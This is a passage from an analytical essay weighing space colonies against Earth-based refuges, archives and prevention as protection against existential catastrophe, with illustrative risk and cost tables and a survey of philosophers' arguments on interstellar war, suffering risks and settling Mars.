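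Deudney also fears that Earth could not stop a distant colony from building dangerous AI. Skran expects people to have either solved the problem of dangerous AI or succumbed to it before an independent colony exists, and he says that settlers would want to survive as much as anyone else. But that desire would not prevent a catastrophe if one careless group could cause it by accident.

### Fear between the stars

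Émile Torres (formerly Phil Torres), the philosopher who wrote the 2018 Nautilus essay against space colonies, thinks war could break out even if everyone wanted peace. Settlers on different worlds would change their bodies, minds and beliefs until they could no longer understand one another. Each world would build defences, and its neighbours would mistake these for preparations to attack and arm themselves in turn. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma.

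On Earth, a government can break the cycle by punishing whoever attacks first. Torres argues that no government could do this between stars. A call for help from a planet 20 light years away would take 20 years to arrive, and the police would take even longer to get there. Deterrence would fail too, because a victim with many neighbours might never learn which one had attacked. A frightened settlement might then decide that striking first was its safest choice.

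In *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, the philosopher John Danaher points out that this shows only that nobody could rule out a war, not that one is likely. He expects isolation to reduce conflict, since people who share no resources with their neighbours and rarely hear from them have little reason to attack.

In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019), the astronomer Milan Ćirković attacks nearly every step of Torres's argument. He says that Torres treats all distances alike, although messages within the solar system take only minutes or hours, and delays of a few years between nearby stars would be no worse than those that ancient empires managed. He adds that diversity will also grow on Earth, where people can reach one another much more easily. If diversity leads to war, he says, the argument implies that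 it should be suppressed on Earth too, which he finds repugnant.

He also thinks that interstellar war would rarely be worth fighting, because defenders would have an overwhelming advantage and anyone who wanted resources could take them from billions of empty stars. This is a persuasive argument against war for resources, but Torres's settlers attack out of fear, so it matters to them whether a first strike could succeed.

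A fast ship could be such a weapon. Roy exaggerates in warning that a space shuttle moving at 10% of light speed would be a planet killer. At 100 tonnes, it would hit with about 11,000 megatons, roughly a tenth of Sagan and Ostro's threshold for a global catastrophe. But a 100,000-tonne colony ship at only 1% of light speed would carry about 108,000 megatons, just over that threshold. A civilisation on one planet might not survive such an attack intact, but one scattered among thousands of habitats probably would, provided that it could detect the next ship before it arrived.

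Ćirković also answers that aggression comes from natural selection, and that our descendants will leave it behind once they can redesign themselves. But elsewhere in the same paper he argues that absurd goals would not take over the Galaxy, because beings bent on building spaceships would defeat and outnumber beings bent on making paperclips. This undermines his answer, since it describes natural selection among civilisations, which favours those that expand. No observation we could make now would show which effect is stronger.

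### More settlements, more chances

Jordan Stone argues in a 2025 essay that colonies could make catastrophe more likely even without a war or much hostility. If physics allows a weapon that nobody can stop, he says, every new independent settlement is another place where someone might build it. His candidates include self-replicating machines that hunt down civilisations, and vacuum decay, which is the vacuum collapse on Toby Ord's list. He puts the chance that vacuum decay is possible at 50%.

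Earlier we assumed that the shared risk to all settlements stayed the same however many there were. If each settlement instead has a chance w of destroying all the others, and a chance a of dying of a local cause, the chance of losing all n settlements becomes

P = 1 − (1 − w)ⁿ × (1 − aⁿ)

The table uses 0.1% per century for w and 10% for a. Both numbers are only illustrative.

| Settlements, including Earth | Chance of losing all of them in a century |
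|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1% |
| 2 | 1.2% |
| 3 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

With these numbers, three settlements are safest, and a hundred are barely safer than Earth alone. Stone's argument is therefore compatible with one or two colonies as insurance. He opposes settling the Galaxy, and wants a ban on interstellar travel until someone designs a government able to prevent such weapons everywhere. He admits that this government would need almost godlike knowledge and power.

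If no unstoppable weapon is possible, w is zero and more settlements are always safer. Better physics might show whether a weapon could trigger vacuum decay. Ćirković has already ruled out one of Torres's examples, a weapon that destroys a whole galaxy by force. Pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take at least as much energy as converting the entire mass of 3,000 Suns would release, and no known process could supply it. A self-replicating machine would not need such a supply, because it could gather what it needed as it spread.

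### Suffering on a larger scale

Survival is good only if the lives that follow are worth living. Torres fears that if there are enormous numbers of future beings, someone will eventually run simulations full of conscious minds in agony, or fill new planets with wild animals that mostly starve or get eaten. Philosophers call such dangers suffering risks, or s-risks. These risks would count against a colony even if it made extinction less likely.

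Ćirković objects that Torres counts the bad simulations but not the good ones, and that wild animals will go on suffering on Earth if people never leave. Their dispute depends on whether happiness can make up for extreme suffering, a moral question that no experiment can resolve. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, expects space settlement to increase total suffering but does not recommend opposing it. He would let its supporters go ahead in exchange for stronger safeguards.

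Caleb Peppiatt goes further in *The Case Against The Stars* (2026). Peppiatt argues that people should not take a step now if it meets four conditions:

- it is effectively irreversible;
- it carries a real risk of catastrophic harm;
- nobody can yet reliably prevent that harm;
- people could postpone it without losing comparable benefits.

Peppiatt thinks that sending microbes or self-copying probes to other stars meets all four conditions, and that founding independent colonies that can found others does too. But Peppiatt thinks people could govern settlement within the solar system more reliably.

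The fourth condition is the most likely to fail when a colony is meant as insurance, because every decade of delay means losing some protection. It is much easier to meet for colonies around other stars, since a colony within the solar system can provide that insurance.

A self-sufficient town on Mars could eventually become the kind of colony that worries Peppiatt, since its people might build their own ships. Kovic (2021), who shares the concern about suffering, wants governments to start on rules for settlement soon but doubts that they will manage it in time. In practice, the rules for a Martian colony would have to be in place by its readiness date, because after that Earth can no longer enforce them by withholding supplies.

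## Would refuges or prevention on Earth do more?

The case for a colony depends on what else the same money, engineers and decades could achieve. In a debate about off-Earth colonies on Arbital, a website for explaining and discussing ideas, Robert Wiblin said that the disagreement was never about whether a Mars colony could help. He argued that people could get something similarly valuable on Earth for a fraction of the price. Paul Crowley suggested a fairer comparison, between the colony and "an equally well funded system of disaster shelters on Earth".

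Turyshev writes the comparison as an inequality. A colony is the better choice if

V × p × (q − e) + B > C

Suppose a colony costs more than an alternative on Earth that would remove half the risk, and the extra cost is a thousandth of the value people put on avoiding the loss of civilisation. Suppose also that the colony has no extra benefits in other areas, such as science. A colony with a 90% chance of survival is then worth its extra cost if the chance that everyone on Earth dies is above 0.25%. If the colony has a 60% chance of survival, the chance that everyone on Earth dies has to be above 1%. If the colony's chance of survival is no greater than the share of the risk that the alternative would remove, the colony is the worse choice however great the danger is, unless its other benefits make up the difference.

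### Disasters that a refuge fits

A refuge is a place where a prepared group can survive a global catastrophe and then help to rebuild. Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, argues that a refuge helps only if a global catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they can help civilisation recover when nobody outside could have managed it alone. The first three columns of the table follow his classification, and the last extends it to a colony.

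| Kind of disaster | Examples | Refuge on Earth | Self-sufficient colony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too destructive | Hostile AI, physics accidents | Would not survive | Little better |
| Not destructive enough | Earthquakes, hurricanes | Not needed | Not needed |
| Very long damage to the environment | Climate change, exploding stars | Little help | Useful if only Earth suffers |
| Rapid death of everyone outside | Germ designed to kill everyone, cobalt bombs | Possibly decisive | Possibly decisive |
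| Global famine | Nuclear winter, impacts, eruptions | Decisive only if nobody else has food | The same |
| Social collapse | Very bad pandemic or war | Might help survivors to organise | Useful if it can send help |

Beckstead doubts that even the fourth row contains a realistic case. A germ would have to reach more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples. A cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon whose casing becomes long-lived radioactive cobalt, would have to spread fallout over the whole Earth, and nobody is publicly known to have built one. In a famine or a social collapse, a refuge would hold only a tiny share of the surviving people and food. Its main advantage would be to have skills, stores and a working organisation in one place.

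Most of this also counts against a colony, but a colony would have an advantage if the damage to Earth were lasting. A bunker with a year's food is useless if the surface stays deadly for a century, whereas a self-sufficient colony would not have to wait for Earth to recover.

The charity evaluator GiveWell funded Beckstead's research. In a blog post, GiveWell (2015) judged extinction much less likely than lesser catastrophes, except possibly in the case of advanced AI. It thought recovery from those lesser catastrophes was more likely than not.

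### Bunkers, submarines and islands

Governments have already built many shelters. Beckstead reports that Switzerland has bunker space for its whole population, with food for four and a half months. Interest in shelters has grown since Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Switzerland plans to modernise its older shelters, and in 2025 the head of Germany's civil protection office proposed finding space for a million people in tunnels, metro stations and car parks.

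These are war shelters, but Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes*, set a much higher standard, that a refuge be completely independent of Earth's surface. It could be underground, underwater or in space. It would need permanent residents, because nobody knows when a catastrophe will come. It would also need enough secrecy to keep desperate outsiders from breaking in. The residents would have to store food, grow it or make it chemically. Making food chemically takes less energy than growing it, but the meals may be unpleasant. An underground refuge would overheat unless it could lose heat to rock, groundwater or ice.

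A submarine used as a refuge can lose its heat to the sea. In *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe* (2017), Turchin and Green proposed converting an American Ohio-class submarine into a refuge. It carries 155 people and 24 missiles of 59 tonnes each. Supplies weighing as much as the missiles would last five years if each person used 5 kilograms a day. The submarine could also go only about five years without an overhaul in port, because corrosion and marine growth damage the hull.

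Turchin and Green think Beckstead underestimates engineered pandemics and radioactive contamination, the two cases where isolation matters most. Even so, they put the chance that submarines would ensure human survival at only 1% to 10%, depending on the catastrophe. Submarine crews are also still mostly men, which would make repopulation hard.

An inhabited island needs much less construction. In 2022 the New Zealand researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson looked for island nations that could feed themselves through a severe nuclear winter. Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu appeared the most resilient. New Zealand produces far more food than its five million people eat, but its only oil refinery closed in 2022 and it imports many essential parts. Boyd and Wilson warned that New Zealand society could break down quickly without trade, even with enough food. A Martian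 town would face the same shortage of parts, with far fewer people to make them and no breathable air.

Stored food is cheap for a small group. About 600 grams of dry rice a day provides 2,100 kilocalories, so at $500 a tonne, a year's supply for one person costs roughly $110. Five years of rice for 10,000 people would cost $5.5 million, plus storage and whatever else they needed for a healthy diet. The same supply for everyone on Earth would cost about $4.5 trillion, and buying that much would push up prices and leave poor people hungry now.

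ALLFED, the group Denkenberger co-founded, therefore studies foods that people could start producing after the catastrophe. These include seaweed, sugar from wood and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. A 2024 study led by Florian Jehn calculated that seaweed farms could grow the equivalent of 45% of the world's food demand within 9 to 14 months of a nuclear war. People could eat only part of the harvest because seaweed contains so much iodine, and most would go to animal feed and fuel. Nobody has tried to expand production that fast, but success would save far more people than the few thousand a refuge would.

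### Costs and weak points

*Should We Colonize Space To Mitigate X-Risk?* (Nick D and Rob S, 2019) compares a sealed town for 4,000 families on Earth with a Martian town of the same size. Its two writers, one favouring shelters on Earth and the other colonies, had to write it jointly for a contest. The table sets their figures beside Turchin and Green's, and its last column is a rough judgement.

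| Refuge | People | Time without help | Cost | Earliest date | Likely way to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converted submarine | 100–300 | 6 months to 5 years | about $1 billion | 2025 | Corrosion, conflict aboard |
| New refuge submarine | 200–500 | 2 years or more | $2 billion | 2030 | Breakdown with no port |
| Fleet of ten | 2,000–5,000 | 2 years or more | $100 billion | 2040 | The same fault in every vessel |
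| Sealed town on Earth | 16,000 | Indefinite, in theory | $1 billion | None given | Lost funding, intruders |
| Martian town | 16,000 | Indefinite, in theory | $1.6–160 billion for transport | None given | Missing parts, air failure |

The date given for converting a submarine into a refuge has passed, and no navy has announced such a conversion. Turchin and Green put the starting price of a space refuge above $1 trillion, based on the cost of the International Space Station.

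The cost estimate for the Martian town is much too low. Nick D and Rob S took Musk's estimate of $100 billion to $10 trillion for a self-sustaining city of a million people and reduced it in proportion to the population. But a town with 1.6% of the people would still need the same kinds of machines and medicines, and it would have far fewer workers to make them.

Their $1 billion price for the town on Earth is also too low, because it only covers an office building the size of the Pentagon. If the residents grew their crops under lamps, as in Turyshev's town, lighting and dehumidifying the farms would take about 140 megawatts. Nuclear power at $10,000 a kilowatt would add $1.4 billion, not including the cost of the farms. William Dempster, the chief engineer of Biosphere 2, told them that a sealed habitat becomes orders of magnitude harder to build if it must also supply its own energy and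 outside conditions. Still, builders on Earth would have breathable air, and the 16,000 residents could evacuate if the air system failed, instead of dying.

The advocate of colonies ended up conceding that people should build refuges on Earth first.

### Does space make isolation more reliable?

The advocate of shelters also conceded that a government that lost interest could close a refuge on Earth and send everyone home, whereas bringing thousands of colonists back from Mars would take several years and cost billions of dollars. The United States stopped using one refuge, a secret bunker built for Congress under a hotel in West Virginia, after a journalist revealed it in the early 1990s.

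A refuge on Earth can also lose its isolation gradually. The managers of Biosphere 2 were right to pump in oxygen, but residents who can always ask for help may never find out what they need to survive without it. Military submarines change crews every few months, and each new crew could bring a slow-developing infection aboard.

In the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *The goodness of being multi-planetary*, Anders Sandberg, a researcher on existential risk, defends Musk's plans partly because Mars offers a long quarantine, a delay in communication and distance from Earth's weapons. He accepts that refuges on Earth would be much cheaper and is unsure that space is the best use of the money, but he thinks spending a few billion dollars on trying is reasonable. A refuge can help against dangers nobody has foreseen, and sealed habitats designed for Mars could also serve on Earth.

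That is a good defence of research, but it doesn't justify a trillion-dollar city. The argument that a colony is hard to abandon is also weaker than it looks, because until the colony is self-sufficient, a government can abandon it by cancelling the supply ships, and the colonists would die. Their presence might make cancellation politically harder, but only by putting their lives at risk to protect the programme's funding.

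Money spent on colonies might not otherwise go to shelters. Gottlieb points out that space attracts funds that would never have gone to other protection against catastrophe, and Baum and colleagues suggest adding refuges to missions that will fly anyway for science, politics or profit. If Musk would otherwise spend his fortune on something unrelated to survival, a colony would divert less money from other protection than its price suggests. It would still compete with that protection for engineers and political attention.

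### Backing up knowledge instead of people

A data archive is a much cheaper kind of backup. *A Lunar Backup Record of Humanity* estimates that 30 million books would take up 60 terabytes and 84.5 million journal articles about 90. Together they would fit on half a dozen large hard drives. In a 2013 test, NASA sent data by laser from lunar orbit to Earth at 622 megabits a second, but from Earth to lunar orbit at only about 20. At the slower rate, the books and articles would take nearly two years to send. Films, genetic data and satellite images would bring the total to 10,700 terabytes, which would take well over a century. It therefore makes sense to load the archive before launch, as the proposal suggests, and use the laser only for new material.

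The proposal would put an archive on the Moon because a disaster might destroy archives on Earth, or survivors might never find them. But survivors without a space programme could not reach the Moon, so they would need the right receiver and someone to operate the transmitter. For the price of one lunar landing, people could put durable copies in thousands of libraries, mines and monasteries. One such project, Memory of Mankind, stores ceramic tablets in an Austrian salt mine.

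### Preventing each disaster

Refuges and colonies help only after a catastrophe has happened. By the earlier estimate, a colony with a 50% chance of survival would remove 1.7 percentage points of existential risk from engineered pandemics. Halving the chance of such a pandemic would reduce the risk by the same amount, and would also save everyone on Earth in the cases where the pandemic was prevented.

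Much more could be done to prevent pandemics on Earth. *Discounting, Buck-Passing, and Existential Risk Mitigation* (Gottlieb, 2022) repeats Toby Ord's finding that the international body responsible for the ban on biological weapons had a yearly budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. Laboratories can search sewage and airport samples for unfamiliar genetic sequences, which might reveal a slow-acting germ before anyone falls ill. In 2021 an American commission on biodefence proposed spending $10 billion a year for ten years on such monitoring, vaccines and protective equipment.

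Arms control has worked on a large scale. The world had about 70,000 nuclear weapons in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 now. Smaller arsenals would also make a nuclear war less deadly, because fewer cities would burn and produce soot. But agreements can lapse, as New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, did in February 2026.

Cutting emissions costs far more than arms control, with worldwide investment in clean energy at around $2 trillion a year. Most of that buys electricity and transport that people would have to pay for anyway, so the full sum couldn't be spent on settling Mars instead. Cutting emissions also protects harvests and coasts for people living now, whether or not warming could ever threaten the species.

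Asteroid deflection is the furthest along. Turyshev notes that the DART test cut the time its target takes to orbit a larger asteroid by 33 minutes. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) reports Jason Matheny's estimate that a $20 billion deflection system would cost $2.50 per year of human life saved.

That price is low because the calculation includes a very large number of future lives. If 10 billion people are alive at any time for the next 1.6 million years, halving a one-in-a-million chance of extinction saves 8 billion years of life on average. By the same method, a trillion-dollar colony that lowered the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would cost six cents per year of life saved. Almost anything that reduces the risk of extinction looks cheap by this method, so the price is of little use without the same calculation for the alternatives.

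Prevention is also limited, because each measure deals with one kind of threat. An asteroid telescope is no help against a virus or a danger that nobody has thought of yet.

### A comparison in numbers

Suppose there is a 1% chance over the next century of a catastrophe that would end humanity's prospects if nobody prepared, spread evenly over the years. Prevention would stop a fifth of these catastrophes. Refuges on Earth would carry humanity through 30% of them, and a self-sufficient colony through 80%. The risk each option removes is

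1% × share of catastrophes × years in working order ÷ 100

All the inputs are illustrative, and the costs cover the whole century.

| Option | Ready in | Cost | Risk removed (percentage points) | Points per $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuges on Earth | 10 years | $50 billion | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| Prevention | 10 years | $100 billion | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Cheap colony | 30 years | $100 billion | 0.56 | 0.56 |
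| Cheap colony | 60 years | $100 billion | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Cheap colony | 90 years | $100 billion | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Expensive colony | 30 years | $1 trillion | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Expensive colony | 60 years | $1 trillion | 0.32 | 0.03 |

Compared with refuges and prevention on Earth, a $100 billion colony ranks first for risk reduction per dollar if it is ready in 30 years, second if it takes 60 and last if it takes 90. A $1 trillion colony would rank last even if it were ready today. A cost of $100 billion is very optimistic. Shipping 30 tonnes of equipment for each of 10,000 people would cost $30 billion at $100 a kilogram and $300 billion at $1,000 a kilogram, not including the cost of designing and building the equipment.

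Refuges, prevention and a colony could be combined. Building more refuges would help only up to a point, because some disasters would destroy or outlast any number of them. If people had already paid for refuges and prevention, a colony ready in 60 years would reduce the risk by a further 0.16 points, assuming it protected against everything the refuges did. Whether that is worth $1 trillion depends on how much people value the distant future.

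The colony also compares better over a longer period, because people on Earth would have to keep paying for refuges and prevention but not for a colony that could support itself. Over 500 years at the same yearly risk, the $1 trillion colony ready in 60 years lowers the risk by about 0.34 percentage points per $100 billion, compared with 0.19 for prevention and 0.58 for refuges.

The table leaves out the greatest advantage of prevention, which is that it makes catastrophes less likely, as neither refuges nor a colony would. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median expert gave a 20% chance that a catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. Stopping a fifth of such catastrophes would lower that chance by four percentage points.

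### Should people leave Mars alone?

The philosopher Ian Stoner argued in 2017 that people should not colonise Mars because doing so would damage an object of scientific interest. He thinks destructive study of such an object is acceptable only if it leaves the object's value intact and no gentler method would work. He also thinks visitors to a wilderness should leave it as if they had never come. A town of people and their microbes would violate both principles.

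Stoner accepts that a strong enough reason could override these duties, but he doesn't think survival is one. He argues that people would take war and environmental destruction with them, and that asteroid surveys, seed banks and better archives could help protect civilisation from Earth without disturbing Mars.

In *Space Colonization and Existential Risk*, a 2019 reply, Gottlieb compares settling Mars to retrieving a vial from a newly found pyramid. The vial is the best hope of curing cancer, but getting it out would destroy the pyramid. He thinks people should try even if there is a 70% chance of destroying the pyramid without getting the vial. The remaining 30% is meant as a cautious estimate of a Mars colony's chance of success, and he considers saving the whole species an even stronger reason to try. Mars might also be a step towards a better refuge.

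The weak point in Gottlieb's argument is the phrase "best hope". If a nearby clinic could provide most of the cure for a hundredth of the price, destroying the pyramid would be much harder to defend. Gottlieb answers that measures on Earth cover fewer threats, and he cites Beckstead's doubts about refuges. But most of those doubts also apply to Mars, and Beckstead expected biosecurity, nuclear security and emergency food production to do more good than refuges. Gottlieb also gives no calculation for the 30%, and he accepts that proving a duty to settle Mars would require comparing settlement with nuclear disarmament and action on climate change.

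He is more convincing when he argues that the scientific objection is not absolute. If a colony were the only way to prevent extinction, few people would reject it to avoid contaminating Mars.

### Leaving it to the next generation

Gottlieb argues that people might never invest in a colony, even if it were the best investment, because they place less value on benefits to future generations. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a death in 75 years counts for 2.6% as much as a death today. In one telephone survey, people were willing to give up 45 lives a century from now to save one today. The figure was as high as 243 in another survey, but about three when a question was worded differently. The size of the bias is uncertain, and part of it may reflect how close people feel to those who benefit rather than the delay itself.

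Each generation would also be tempted to leave the task to the next, because the generation that starts a colony pays for it, while most of the protection goes to people who are not yet born and can't pay anything back. Apollo is a poor counterexample, because the United States was racing a rival it already feared. By 1972, more than 60% of Americans in one survey thought the country was spending too much on space.

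Supporters could try to justify a colony by its near-term benefits, such as mining the Moon for helium-3, a possible fusion fuel. Gottlieb replies that mining needs machines and perhaps a small crew, not a self-sufficient city. Disease monitoring doesn't have this problem, because it protects the people who pay for it.

He expects an emergency or a dictatorship to overcome this reluctance, and he fears both. In an emergency, such as an asteroid due in three years, haste would lead to terrible mistakes. A dictatorship determined to last for ever might build colonies efficiently and make life in them miserable. To avoid relying on either, he favours citizens' assemblies that advise on behalf of future generations, or even a second legislative chamber to represent them. An assembly that took its job seriously would also have to consider refuges and disease control, and might well fund those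 first.
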